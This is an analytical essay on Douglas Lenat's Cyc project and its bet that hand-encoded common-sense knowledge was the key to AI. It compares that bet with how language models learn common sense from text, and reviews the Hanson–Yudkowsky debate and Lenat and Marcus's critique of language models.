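# What large language models show about Cyc's bet on common-sense knowledge

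## What Cyc bet on and what it predicted

Cyc is a long-running artificial intelligence project that set out to give computers common sense, the everyday knowledge that people assume others have and rarely state, such as that a person cannot be in two places at once. The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat started it in 1984 and worked on it until his death in 2023. Lenat held that AI was stuck mainly because its programs knew too little. His remedy was hand-encoding, in which people write the missing knowledge, one statement at a time, in a formal language that a computer can reason with. Decades later, language models (neural networks trained to predict the next piece of text) learned broad common sense from ordinary writing, without anyone entering it by hand. That reopened the question of which parts of Lenat's view were right.

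Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) recounts that Lenat left a post at Stanford in 1984 to head AI research at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation in Austin, Texas. The consortium was formed in answer to Japan's Fifth Generation project, a heavily funded national AI programme, and it could fund a decade of work on a scale few universities could match. In the mid-1990s the Cyc group became a company, Cycorp. Lenat never presented the project as safe, and the profile *Doug Lenat* quotes his view that anyone offered a "2-10% chance" of changing how the world works should take it.

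### Why programs stall

Lenat based the bet on his experience with two earlier programs. His thesis program AM, the Automated Mathematician, started with about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics (rules of thumb for what to try next), and combined them to find worthwhile new concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also devise new heuristics. Lenat ran it for several thousand hours of computer time in half a dozen fields, and twice won a war-game tournament with fleets it had helped to design. Both programs made a burst of discoveries and then stalled. *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) gives Lenat's explanation. He had expected the limit to be computing time, and had hoped it would be the need for new ways of representing ideas, but he concluded that the programs lacked ordinary knowledge of the world. He thought their methods were probably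 adequate and their starting stock of knowledge was too small. People learn new things by relating them to things they already know, so a program that starts with little knowledge will learn slowly and won't learn much.

Two programs by one researcher are thin evidence for such a general lesson, and a program that stalls might just as well lack a good way of learning. Edward Feigenbaum, Lenat's co-author and a pioneer of AI at Stanford, had a better-documented case in Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one compound, C20H43N, the geometry of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 candidate structures, and each addition of knowledge reduced that number. The rules of chemical valence cut it to 14,715,814, rules for reading a mass spectrometer to 1,284,792, and first principles of chemistry to 1,074,648. Rules for interpreting nuclear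 magnetic resonance then left only one candidate, so there was nothing left to search.

Lenat and Feigenbaum drew on cases like this for what they called the Knowledge Principle, which holds that a program performs a hard task well mainly because of the specific knowledge it can use. They also offered a bolder hypothesis, that intelligent behaviour requires no sophisticated, undiscovered control structure, because strategies for reasoning are themselves just more knowledge. Dendral is good evidence for the principle but much weaker evidence for the hypothesis, since the program worked in a narrow field where specialists could say what they knew.

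Expert systems, the family of programs that Dendral helped to found, had a known weakness: they were narrow. Their builders interviewed specialists and wrote down the answers as if-then rules. Between 50 and 1,000 rules were often enough for competent work on a single task, but outside that task the programs produced nonsense. Lenat liked to tell of a medical program that diagnosed measles in his Chevrolet because it had no rule restricting diseases to living things. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum gave a version of this story only as something that a skin-disease program might do with a ten-year-old car that had reddish spots.

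People cope better than programs at the edge of what they know. An engineer with an unfamiliar circuit can fall back on general electronics, then on an analogy with water pipes, then on shaking the device. Lenat and Feigenbaum's Breadth Hypothesis was that intelligence in a new situation depends on increasingly general knowledge and on analogies with distant fields. They conceded that they had weaker evidence for it than for the Knowledge Principle. Testing it would require a knowledge base (a store of explicit statements that a program can look up and reason over) far larger than any that existed.

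### The three-stage plan

Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd published the first plan in *CYC* (1985). A small team would encode about 400 articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, chosen to be as different as possible. From 1988 to 1993 a larger staff would add the other 30,000 or so, mostly by copying the entry for a similar article and editing it, so that "tigers" would be a quick variation on "lions". At one paragraph per person per day, this came to about 150 person-years. The team could check the plan by counting how many new common-sense entries each article required. In 1985 the average was still dozens, and they guessed that after a few thousand articles it would settle at about one new entry for every ten articles. If it did not fall, the stock of common sense was not converging.

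By 1987 the encyclopedia had become the first of three planned stages. People would enter a broad base of knowledge by hand until the system could learn faster by reading. Once it had caught up with everything humanity knows, it would have to do its own research to learn more. Lenat and Feigenbaum drew the stages as three curves, plotting the rate of learning against the amount already known. The rate for hand-encoding is roughly constant. The rate for discovery starts near zero and rises as knowledge accumulates. Learning from language is fastest in the middle of the graph and stops at the frontier of human knowledge. Lenat and Feigenbaum argued that every program written so far sat at the far left, where the discovery curve is almost flat.

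They estimated that the first stage would take fewer than a million frames (a frame is a record of one concept and its properties), about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They thought a million frames was roughly what a person knows. One estimate of that figure multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each. Another, from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, multiplied four lasting memories an hour by the 200,000 hours between birth and the age of 21. The agreement between these estimates is weak evidence, because each rests on a guess about what counts as one item. They expected the reading stage to take perhaps another decade. They claimed overwhelming evidence for the Knowledge Principle, a moderate basis for the three stages, and only suggestive evidence that anyone could finish the job before 2000.

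Lenat thought a program must already know a great deal before it can read. Lenat (1995), in *CYC*, illustrated this with a pair of sentences. In one, the police arrest the demonstrators because "they" feared violence; in the other, because "they" advocated violence. The grammar is identical, so a reader needs some knowledge of police and demonstrators to tell who "they" are. But a machine also needs to read to get knowledge in bulk. Lenat compared the way out to priming a pump, where somebody pours in water by hand until the pump can draw up the rest. People would first write a million axioms by hand, and machine reading and learning would follow from the mid-1990s.

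### From the printed facts to the unprinted ones

Lenat and his colleagues worked from encyclopedia articles, but they soon focused on what the articles left out. The first was a short entry on coke, a hard, gray, porous fuel used to extract metal from ore. They recorded those facts, then listed what the writer had expected every reader to know already: if you split a piece of coke, each half is still coke; fuel is typically used up as it releases its energy; and people run an industrial process because what comes out is worth more than what goes in. The team was surprised by how much of this knowledge concerned economics and human motives.

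The team took another example from the AI pioneer John McCarthy: "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." Any reader can infer that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To infer this, a program needs to have stored that people react only to events they know about, that they must be alive to hear of them, that each person lives for one continuous stretch of time, and that news about famous people spreads, especially to their old enemies. The team continued its analysis down to why people pass on news at all, which it took to be the listener's curiosity and the speaker's self-importance.

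Yuxi Liu's 2025 essay, the fullest outside account of Cyc's history, dates the change of focus to around 1990 and calls it a move "from the black to the white", from the words on the page to the unstated knowledge in the white space around them. Lenat's own papers suggest a more gradual change. The 1985 procedure already had a step for unstated knowledge. The 1987 paper ranked that knowledge well above the stated facts, and by 1995 Lenat was describing the whole project as automating the white space in documents.

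### How Cyc holds and uses a fact

Cyc stores each fact or rule as an assertion, a single sentence in a logical language called CycL. A very simple one looks like this:

`(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)`

The sign `#$` marks a term in Cyc's vocabulary, and `genls` means that everything in the first class also belongs to the second, so the formula means that dogs are mammals. The earliest version of Cyc used frames, which are little more than forms with blanks to fill in and so handle facts like this well. Frames were awkward for relations among three things, such as Austin lying between Dallas and San Antonio, and for statements about what one party believes that another wants. The team therefore moved to a richer language based on predicate calculus, the standard notation of modern logic, even though this meant changing the foundations of a system already in use.

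Cyc uses an inference engine, a program that derives new statements from those in the knowledge base by matching facts to rules and chaining the results. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how Cyc could flag a possible case of insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had once sat next to each other, and Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. Each link in the chain is an explicit statement, so a person can read the chain and dispute any part of it. The general engine was slow on such a large knowledge base, and Cycorp eventually added more than a thousand specialised ones.

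Most common-sense statements are false in some situations. You can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery, and in total darkness you can see neither. Cyc handles this by grouping assertions into contexts that share background assumptions, such as that there is enough light and that the people involved are awake, healthy and able to see. An assertion counts as true only within its context, and to use it in another, the system must add any of its assumptions that the new context lacks. A vampire novel can have its own context, so that its assertions don't contradict those of ordinary biology. Even within a context, most assertions hold only by default, and the system weighs arguments for and against a conclusion. Lenat had tried attaching a numerical certainty to every assertion but gave it up because dozens of people would have been making up numbers for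 hundreds of thousands of rules.

### The forecasts and the outcome

| Year of forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | About 30,000 encyclopedia articles encoded by 1993, for some 150 person-years | By 1995, roughly 100,000 concepts and a million assertions, after about 100 person-years |
| 1987 | Hand-encoding stage complete in a decade, for 200 person-years and $50 million | Still adding knowledge by hand in 2016; about 2,000 person-years and $200 million in all |
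| 1987 | Research beyond the human frontier within about three decades | None |
| About 1990 | Self-sustained reading by about 1995 | None |
| 2001 | 100 million assertions by 2007 | About 30 million by the early 2020s |

The forecasts from the 1980s come from Lenat's papers. The two later ones and the final totals come from Liu, who pieced them together from talks, interviews and press reports. The most important forecast, that Cyc would be reading by 1995, is easy to confirm because Lenat repeated the mid-1990s date in November 1995. By then the knowledge base held the million hand-made axioms that were supposed to make this possible. He wrote that the project was moving toward the transition point and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high.

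Estimates of how much priming Cyc needed also kept growing. The original figure was a million axioms. Press accounts that Liu collected put the break-even point at ten million facts in 1991, and in 2001 Lenat gave 100 million as the number of things a typical person knows. Some of this growth is a change of units, since one frame can hold many facts. But a threshold that keeps rising as the project approaches it is hard to test, and there may have been no threshold at all.

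The labour came to about ten times the 1987 estimate, but the cost is less certain. Cycorp puts spending in the first decade alone at $100 million. In 1995 Lenat reported that the project had taken 100 person-years, which would make the cost $1 million per person-year, whereas Liu's totals imply about $100,000. These rates cannot come from the same accounting, so $200 million is best treated as a rough estimate.

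In 2016 Lenat explained the launch of a commercial venture, Lucid, partly by "the doneness of Cyc". He meant that the general knowledge was largely in place and that most of what remained belonged to specialist fields such as finance or oncology. By the standard of 1987, a "done" Cyc should have been able to read about oncology itself. But MIT Technology Review reported that Lucid's chief executive described interviewing a client's experts, going through its documents, and then putting the knowledge into Cyc, so people were still supplying the knowledge after three decades.

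Outsiders could never inspect Cyc properly. The physicist and software entrepreneur Stephen Wolfram knew Lenat for some forty years and repeatedly asked to try the system. Wolfram recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)* that Lenat promised him access several times but it never came. Cyc may therefore have made some progress in private. But a company with a machine that taught itself probably wouldn't have kept quiet about it while selling database integration and search, and Liu, writing in 2025, found no sign of autonomous learning.

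### Five claims inside one bet

Lenat's bet combined at least five ideas, and a person can accept some and reject the rest. A failed forecast therefore does not show which idea was wrong.

1. What holds AI back is a lack of knowledge, not a lack of clever design. This is the knowledge-is-key thesis. It has a mild form, that knowledge matters more than most researchers thought, and the extreme form of 1987, that no unknown mechanism is required.

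2. Common sense is not written down, so people must enter it. Lenat had two grounds for this. Writers leave common sense out, because to state it would confuse or insult the reader. And the programs of the 1980s could extract almost nothing from raw text, whatever it contained. That second ground carried a date: Lenat and Feigenbaum called hand-crafting the fastest method "in the 80's", not the fastest for all time.

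3. A system must hold its knowledge as logical statements. The 1987 paper is a little softer than this. It asks that much of the knowledge be explicit, so that other rules can check it, correct it and draw analogies from it, and it allows for compiled forms alongside.

4. Past some threshold of knowledge, a system learns ever faster by reading. Lenat and colleagues compressed this into a slogan in 1985: "the more we know, the more we can learn".

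5. After that, the system makes discoveries of its own. This was the original goal. AM and Eurisko were discovery programs, and Lenat built Cyc to supply what he believed they had lacked.

Cyc could not settle most of these predictions. It never got past the first stage, so nobody saw what a machine with human breadth of knowledge would do next. Language models offer a second test because they acquired broad knowledge in a different way.

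### How a language model gets its knowledge

A neural network is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, often many billions of them. They start out at random values. Engineers take a vast body of mostly human text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the network receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and computes a penalty:

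penalty = −log p(actual next token | tokens so far)

The penalty, using natural logarithms, is about 0.7 if the network gave the right token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave one in a hundred. The program uses calculus to work out which direction to adjust each weight to reduce the penalty, then adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this over trillions of tokens.

The network picks up knowledge because knowledge lowers the penalty, although nothing in the procedure refers to facts and nobody tells the network which facts matter. In one of Lenat's examples from 1995, Mary pours water into a teakettle, and when it whistles she pours the water into her teacup. A network that has learned only English grammar will spread its probability over thousands of nouns at the end of that sentence, while one that has also learned how kettles, whistling, boiling and tea are usually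 connected will put much more of it on "teacup". Over trillions of such predictions, even knowledge that no writer spells out can lower the penalty, provided it leaves some trace in what writers do say.

After pretraining, developers train the model further on examples of good answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a program can check. The result is a set of weights. The model will readily produce the sentence "dogs are mammals", but the weights contain no line for it that an engineer could look up, correct or assign to a context. Wolfram suspects that language models could now generate a great many of the statements that Cyc's staff entered by hand.

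In 2008, before any of these large language models existed, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued over Cyc with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI and co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson admired Lenat's bet on accumulated knowledge, while Yudkowsky thought it misconceived. Their argument was part of a larger one about whether machines would overtake people through a large amount of knowledge or through a few deep insights.

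## The first reading: knowledge was the key and only the hand-encoding was wrong

The most generous reading of Cyc's history is that Lenat correctly identified what machines lacked and then chose a hopeless way of supplying it. The most general AI systems so far are language models, and they became general after engineers trained them on a large share of what people have written. Someone who believed in 1984 that machines mainly lacked knowledge would have expected supplying it to produce more general systems, though not by this route. The result would have surprised people who expected a compact theory of reasoning to come first, with the facts filled in later.

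The best argument for this reading compares two neural networks with the same design and training procedure but different training data. One, trained only on records of chess games, learns to predict chess moves and is useless for anything else. The other, trained on books, manuals, court rulings and message boards, can discuss contract law and pastry. The difference in breadth must therefore come from the text. Even critics of language models acknowledge this breadth. Dietterich (2024), in *What's Wrong with Large Language Models*, wants to replace them with a new kind of large model, yet he describes them as the first broadly knowledgeable AI system anyone has created.

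Lenat's thesis loses little without hand-encoding, since he meant hand-encoding only to give a system enough knowledge to start learning by reading. The bigger problem for the thesis is that he expected knowledge to come before reading, whereas a language model learns to read and learns about the world in the same process.

### Hanson's defence of Cyc

Hanson defended Lenat in a December 2008 blog post titled "I Heart Cyc". Yudkowsky had praised Eurisko as perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built and had dismissed Cyc as a waste of Lenat's life. Hanson replied that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously the lesson that Lenat, its author, drew from it. Lenat had concluded that people overrate architecture, the general design of an AI system as distinct from what it knows. Hanson listed the usual complaints about Cyc, including its logic-like language,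 its reliance on encyclopedia articles, its focus on answering questions rather than acting, and its secrecy. He thought any project of that size would attract such complaints, and he saw no obvious serious mistake in any of the features criticized.

Hanson also expected that if knowledge mattered anywhere near as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge and translate it into their own formats, because no other source came close to its size and scope. A reader pointed out in the comments that no large independent project had done so in a decade and a half. Hanson also predicted that machines able to use Cyc would arrive well before machines able to use ordinary human writing, because Cyc is tidier and easier to parse. Another commenter noted that Google had already copied the web and scanned a large number of books without showing much interest in Cyc. A third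 asked, apparently in disbelief, whether anyone imagined an AI that would skip curated databases and go straight to Wikipedia, then to scanned books and the open web, which is roughly what happened.

Yudkowsky replied that Cyc contained almost no knowledge at all. He proposed testing what the system could still do if every English name in it were replaced with a meaningless random symbol. A chess program would pass because it never depended on the names. He thought Cyc would be left with a little arithmetic and logic. Hanson answered that the test was unfair, since a person whose every word came out as a random symbol couldn't hold a conversation either. A commenter offered a subtler defence, using an analogy to code-breaking. A long enough coded message has only one sensible decoding, and a large enough web of statements about cats, eyes and light might likewise fit only one set of things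 in the world, whatever names its symbols have.

Before training, each word or piece of a word is an arbitrary number to a language model, so the model starts in the condition that Yudkowsky's test would create. It learns everything it knows about cats from how those numbers occur together. This supports the commenter's point that relations among symbols can carry a great deal of knowledge. It doesn't vindicate Cyc, because Cyc's web of statements was tiny by comparison and its programs did not learn from it in this way.

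Hanson retreated a little in July 2011, after debating Yudkowsky in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. He still listed Cyc among his reasons to think that powerful insights into architecture are rare, but he now granted that Cyc had a lot of content and yet did not learn fast. He suggested that it might need more content, or that Lenat might have "sought the wrong content or format". The first explanation could excuse any failure, because someone can always ask for more content. The second is a bigger concession than it seems, because if the format was wrong, Lenat was mistaken both in having people type in the facts and in believing that a system must hold its knowledge as logical statements.

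In the same post, Hanson forecast that the broad abilities of future superintelligences would come "mainly from vast mental content and computational resources", with new designs a minor addition. Even without the reference to Cyc, this forecast summarizes the first reading.

### How prediction teaches what nobody writes down

Lenat held that writers leave common sense out. If so, a machine could read every book in the world and never find it. Anyone who thinks language models vindicate his thesis that knowledge was the key has to explain how they learned common sense from text that leaves it out.

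*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cycorp's staff decided what to enter. They read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer had relied on the reader to settle an ambiguity. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", a reader knows at once that the horse is wet. If "head" is changed to "roof", the barn is wet instead. From this pair the staff extracted the facts that horses have heads, that barns have roofs and that barns do not have heads. They then generalised as far as they safely could, from horses to animals, and added other facts a reader takes for granted: a horse has one head, keeps the same one all its life and doesn't share it with another horse, and the head sits at the top of the neck, faces forward and is about a tenth the size of the body.

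Suppose a network is trained on the same pair of sentences, followed by text that names the wet thing, and that "horse" and "barn" are the only candidates. The training penalty, or loss, is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the network gives to the right word. If the network cannot tell whether the horse or the barn has a roof, it gives each word 0.5, and its loss is 1 bit. If it gives the right word 0.9, its loss falls to about 0.15 bits. Training therefore rewards the network for being able to tell which one has a roof. These probabilities, like those in the table, are illustrative.

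| What the network relies on | p(right word) after "head" | p(right word) after "roof" | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that separates the two | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| A habit of guessing "horse" | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.74 bits |
| Which of the two has a head and which has a roof | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.15 bits |

Because of the second row, a network can get its average loss below 1 bit only by using the difference between "heads" and "roofs". The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a network that ignores that word must give "horse" the same probability, q, both times. Its average loss is then −½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q), which is never less than 1 bit. Training pushes the network to use the difference. After each guess, the correction to the network's score for the right word is proportional to 1 − p, so it is large when the network gives that word a low probability and shrinks as the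 probability rises.

The network's evidence that barns have roofs comes from sentences that take it for granted. People write about storms that tear the roof off a barn, barn roofs that leak, and the price of a new one. Similarly, they write about horses tossing their heads without mentioning that horses have heads. The network predicts these sentences better once its weights reflect such facts, even if nobody has stated them.

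The same goes for one of Lenat and Marcus's favourite examples. They searched the web for whether people believe that cats can breathe, and found tens of millions of pages on related questions but none that answered theirs. The answer is too obvious to write down, so we shouldn't expect a search engine to find it. But vets write about cats that are short of breath, and owners write about cats stuck in airtight places. Someone who panics about a cat in a sealed box plainly believes that cats breathe. Lenat was right that writers don't state common sense, but he was wrong to conclude that a machine couldn't recover it from what they write.

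Wolfram thinks that language models discovered logic much as Aristotle did, by finding patterns in a great many statements, and that they acquired common sense along with it. He is fairly sure, but offers this as a conjecture about what happens inside the models.

Learning by prediction has weaknesses that hand-encoding lacks. Learning a fact cannot lower a network's loss if the fact leaves no trace in anyone's writing, and lowers it by almost nothing if the fact matters to only one prediction in a billion. The network also has to predict the fiction, metaphor and error that fill text; Lenat and Marcus call language a "cloudy mirror" of the world. Cyc's staff could put statements about vampires in a separate context, while a network has to infer from the surrounding words what kind of text it is predicting.

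In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li measured how much knowledge a network can store in its weights. They trained networks on invented biographies, so that they knew exactly how much information the text contained, and then tested how much of it each network had stored. The limit was about 2 bits of knowledge per weight. At that rate, a model with seven billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which by their estimate is more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. The networks reached this limit only when each fact appeared about a thousand times in training. With a hundred appearances, capacity fell to about half.

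For comparison, a short assertion in Cyc consists of three terms from its vocabulary. If the vocabulary has a million terms, each assertion takes about 60 bits, so 30 million of them would take less than 2 billion bits. A fairly small language model therefore has room for Cyc several times over, although training won't necessarily store those particular facts.

By the same figures, a model cannot keep a copy of what it reads. If engineers train that seven-billion-weight model on ten trillion tokens, it has about one bit of storage for every 700 tokens. Learning general patterns saves far more space than learning separate facts, so training favours "animals have heads" over a list of animals that have them. Cyc's staff saved space the same way by hand, using a software tool that helped them generalize from "horse" to "physical object".

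### Who holds this view

No major paper sets out this reading in full. It appears mostly in blog posts, obituaries, conference slides and comment threads. The people who come closest to it each accept a different part of Lenat's bet.

Wolfram wholeheartedly agrees with Lenat that anything worth calling AI needs a lot of built-in knowledge of the world, but he disagrees about the form that knowledge should take. In his own question-answering system, Wolfram|Alpha, the entry for Mars states that it is a planet in the solar system and also includes a procedure for calculating where it will be. He regards logic as one formal system among many, with no special status for describing the world. He thinks the success of language models at common sense strongly suggests that the task never needed deep logical structure, though he allows that a symbolic approach may be far more efficient and perhaps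 more reliable. Because Wolfram has spent forty years building a rival to Cyc, his agreement with Lenat about knowledge is stronger evidence than his preference for computation over logic.

*The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs* (2026), by Anna Rogers, who studies natural language processing, makes the strongest current case that language models depend on human knowledge, though it doesn't mention Lenat. Rogers objects to citing language models as proof of Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", his 2019 claim that general methods which use more computation beat methods built on researchers' own knowledge of a domain. Sutton's first examples were chess and Go, where a program can generate as many games as it likes by playing against itself, and every game ends in an undisputed result. Text, however, has to come from people, and its quality depends on their reasons for writing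 it. Rogers argues that using text written by another model doesn't remove this dependence, since that model learned from people too. She quotes an interview in which Sutton said that language models are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge" and wondered whether systems that learn from experience would replace them.

Rogers concludes that scale has made AI more dependent on handcrafted knowledge and has left researchers with less control over it. Developers now run experiments to find which training texts raise a model's score on chosen tests. To her this looks like the old practice of writing hundreds of rules, except that developers now collect hundreds of examples of each pattern. It also has an old drawback that Cyc's staff would have recognised. A few patterns in language are very common and an enormous number are rare, so a large sample covers the common ones but never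 all the rare ones, and nobody has a list of what is missing.

Rogers shows that language models need human knowledge, but Lenat made the stronger claim that a shortage of knowledge was the main thing holding AI back. A good public library in 1984 contained more knowledge than Cyc ever would, and nobody could get it into a machine in a form the machine could use. A participant in the 2008 comment thread used Go to make this point. People had written hundreds of books of Go problems that could help a keen player become a strong amateur, yet he believed no program played at that level, despite a large cash prize and free access to the books. He argued that getting the information was easy compared with processing it into something that deserved to be called knowledge.

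That is the best objection to the first reading. Defenders of that reading can reply that the method people eventually found is short and general, and that without the text it would yield no knowledge of horses or barns. Both sides can be right, because the method and the text were each necessary. But then "mainly a lack of knowledge" is a claim about how to divide the credit between them, and the success of language models alone cannot settle it.

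Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, agrees that Lenat chose the right problem but accepts very little else in this reading. In his 2023 obituary of Lenat, Marcus compares common sense to a mountain range. He writes that Lenat "picked the critical mountain" but did not get across, and that others will need a different path. Marcus doesn't think language models have solved common sense either.

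Builders of knowledge-based systems take this reading most literally. In *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues (2026) keep the explicit knowledge and change only who enters it, giving the job to a language model that starts from the deep knowledge resources people have already built. They hope this will let knowledge-based AI scale up, as graphics chips did for neural networks. If entry by hand was the only thing wrong with Cyc, this kind of project should now succeed. So far they have reported an initial experiment, which is too little to judge by.

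The Hacker News commenter kmeisthax uses the resemblance between Cyc and language models to criticise both. He or she describes them as two attempts to prime the same "knowledge pump" with a massive dump of data, in place of the search and continual learning that real discovery requires. The comparison is fair for pretraining, but it fits less well with the later stage in which models are trained on problems whose solutions a program can check, since that is a form of search.

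### Scoring the 2008 debate

In 2023 an online retrospective reviewed about 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, from the first blog posts to essays of 2013, and scored the predictions that later events had tested. The criterion for each was whose view would have made the outcome less surprising.

The retrospective sided with Yudkowsky on Cyc's prospects without much hesitation. Modern systems don't need to import anything from Cyc, and they outperform it at almost everything. By 2011 Yudkowsky was already saying that each passing year had further falsified Cyc's promise, and that trend has continued. The retrospective did note that Cycorp still had customers and could still offer conclusions that a person can audit, which neural networks could not. A determined supporter could therefore say that Cyc might still succeed, which is possible but has little evidence behind it.

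Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement over the importance of human content was harder to score. Hanson thought accumulated culture was the main source of human power. He said that if a group of people with better-designed brains were isolated in a forest, the rest of us would still outcompete them because we have so much more to build on. Yudkowsky drew the opposite lesson from other animals. He argued that some of them had been doing things for millions of years longer than people had, but people overtook them because of the design of the human brain. He thought a machine with the right architecture could skip most of what humanity had learned.

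Yudkowsky claimed a win in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself. It needed neither human games nor centuries of human Go theory, and it became stronger than the versions that had learned from human games. Hanson replied that this was a very small piece of evidence, since he had always accepted that a narrow tool could improve quickly without much content. Go suits Yudkowsky's case unusually well because its rules completely describe the world of the game.

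The retrospective contrasted AlphaGo Zero with two later systems, DeepMind's for StarCraft II and OpenAI's for Dota 2. Both games involve hidden information and are messier than Go, and the retrospective reported that neither system could train without starting from human data. That is true of DeepMind's system, but OpenAI's started by playing randomly against itself. Its engineers did, however, design its rewards by hand and script some of its choices. The games therefore support Hanson's view less than they seemed to.

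Language models are a stronger one. Developers trained GPT-4, the most general system of the time, on a significant fraction of everything people have written, and they chose the mixture with great care. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model credited 18 people with work on data, more than on architecture but fewer than on infrastructure. The retrospective therefore leaned towards Hanson, provided that language models have more to do with future general intelligence than AlphaGo Zero does, which it considered uncertain. It concluded that neither man had stated his view clearly enough to claim that events supported it.

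Some readers thought the verdict was too timid and that Hanson should simply have won the point. One wrote that the systems closest to being useful in 2023 relied heavily on imitating human experts, and that game-playing programs were the exception. Others thought the retrospective had made Hanson's position sound more reasonable than it was. "Human content matters a lot" is a much milder claim than the one he made in 2008, when he admired Cyc and also believed that intelligence would take a great deal of separate engineering for separate skills. He had dismissed as fantasy the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into a well-chosen mathematical design, which roughly describes how engineers make a language model. The second objection seems better, because Hanson was right that the content would matter but wrong about how systems would acquire it.

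In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) warns against giving Yudkowsky's forecasts too much weight. In the discussion below it, one commenter gave a similarly mixed judgment, calling Cyc a clear dead end but judging Hanson's general view, that content and computing power are central, closer to the truth than Yudkowsky's.

One reader of the 2023 retrospective wrote that if people are still arguing about how a prediction turned out after the time for it has passed, it may have been closer to astrology than to forecasting. That is harsh, but it fits Hanson's record on Cyc well. Both of his specific predictions failed: that serious projects would import Cyc's knowledge, and that machines would be able to use Cyc long before they could use ordinary prose. His prediction that content would matter a great deal did well, but he never specified how much content, in what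 form, or compared with what.

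## Lenat and Marcus: language models still need explicit reasoning

Lenat lived to see ChatGPT but did not take it as proof that he had been right. He spent part of his last year working with Gary Marcus on an account of what Cyc had taught him. According to Marcus, the draft had reached nearly 40,000 words when Lenat fell ill. Lenat then wrote a shorter paper, which Marcus helped to polish, and they released it on 31 July 2023, a month before Lenat died.

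Lenat and Marcus grant that language models have breadth, but argue that the models still lack the explicit reasoning Cyc had. Explicit reasoning proceeds in separate steps from stated premises, so a person can check each step and where it came from.

### Plausible rather than correct

Lenat and Marcus first point out that developers train language models to produce plausible text, which is often but not always true. When a doctor asked ChatGPT for the source of a surprising answer, it cited a nonexistent article, giving the names of a real journal and real contributors. Lawyers got into trouble with a court for citing six cases that did not exist. The models also changed their behaviour from one month to the next and failed everyday questions that no adult would get wrong. Lenat and Marcus attribute these failures to weak knowledge, weak reasoning and weak models of how the world works.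 They compare a language model to the fast, automatic thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, and Cyc to the slow, deliberate thinking he called System 2.

Their complaint about training applies more to pretraining than to later training. When developers train a model on problems whose solutions a program can check, they reward correct answers, not just plausible ones. But no program can check the answers to most questions people ask, including whether a medical reference supports the claim it is cited for.

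### Sixteen capabilities

Lenat and Marcus list 16 capabilities that a general AI should have before anyone trusts it where mistakes have serious consequences. The items fall into four groups, though Lenat and Marcus don't divide them.

| Group | Capabilities |
|---|---|
| Kinds of inference | Deduction; induction (generalising from cases); analogy; abduction (inferring the best explanation); revising beliefs; weighing arguments for and against |
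| Language and context | Words such as "every" and "some"; phrases such as "hopes that" and "believes that"; keeping track of the context in which a statement holds; modelling what other people know and want |
| Self-knowledge and explanation | Explaining an answer down to its sources; knowing the limits of its own knowledge; ethical principles that users can inspect |
| Practical demands | Enough speed; enough language, perception and movement for the task; broad and deep knowledge |

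They treat planning and learning as combinations of these. Four of the demands do most of the work in their argument.

Lenat and Marcus think a user should be able to keep asking an AI system "why?" and get more and more basic explanations, ending in first principles or accepted facts. Every fact and rule used should have a known source. They admit that people seldom hold each other to this standard, but they think decisions about health or money call for it.

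**Deduction** includes concluding that Andorra has borders because countries have borders and Andorra is a country. It also covers simple arithmetic, exhaustive search (a chess player resigns after seeing that every line loses) and spotting contradictions. It requires care with the word "not", because failing to find that a patient has an allergy is different from finding that she has none.

**Revising beliefs.** Almost everything people know is true only by default. Even the rule that each person has an older biological mother must have had an exception, or there would already have been infinitely many people. A trustworthy system has to withdraw conclusions when new information undercuts them, and in critical work it may have to tell people that an earlier answer was wrong. Unlike a language model's weights, Cyc contains a record of the premises each argument used, which makes it possible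 to find the conclusions that relied on a false premise.

**Quantifiers and nested beliefs.** "Every Swede has a king" and "Every Swede has a mother" have the same grammar but different logical forms:

- ∃x ∀y (Swede(y) → king(x, y)): there is one person who is king to every Swede.
- ∀y (Swede(y) → ∃x mother(x, y)): each Swede has a mother, not necessarily the same one.

People pick the right form without noticing, because they know about monarchies and families. They also understand sentences that put one state of mind inside another, such as one about what Ukraine hopes the United States believes Putin plans. Many commercial knowledge bases cannot easily represent such sentences, because they store only triples of a subject, a relation and an object. In Cycorp's examples, "Casey works as an engineer" fits a triple, but "Casey believes that Lara performed the patient examination" fits only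 with a lot of contortion.

Accepting all four demands means accepting most of Cyc's design. They require stored sentences with sources, written in a very expressive language, and an inference engine that can chain those sentences together. The list is less neutral than it looks, since Lenat had spent forty years building a system with those features.

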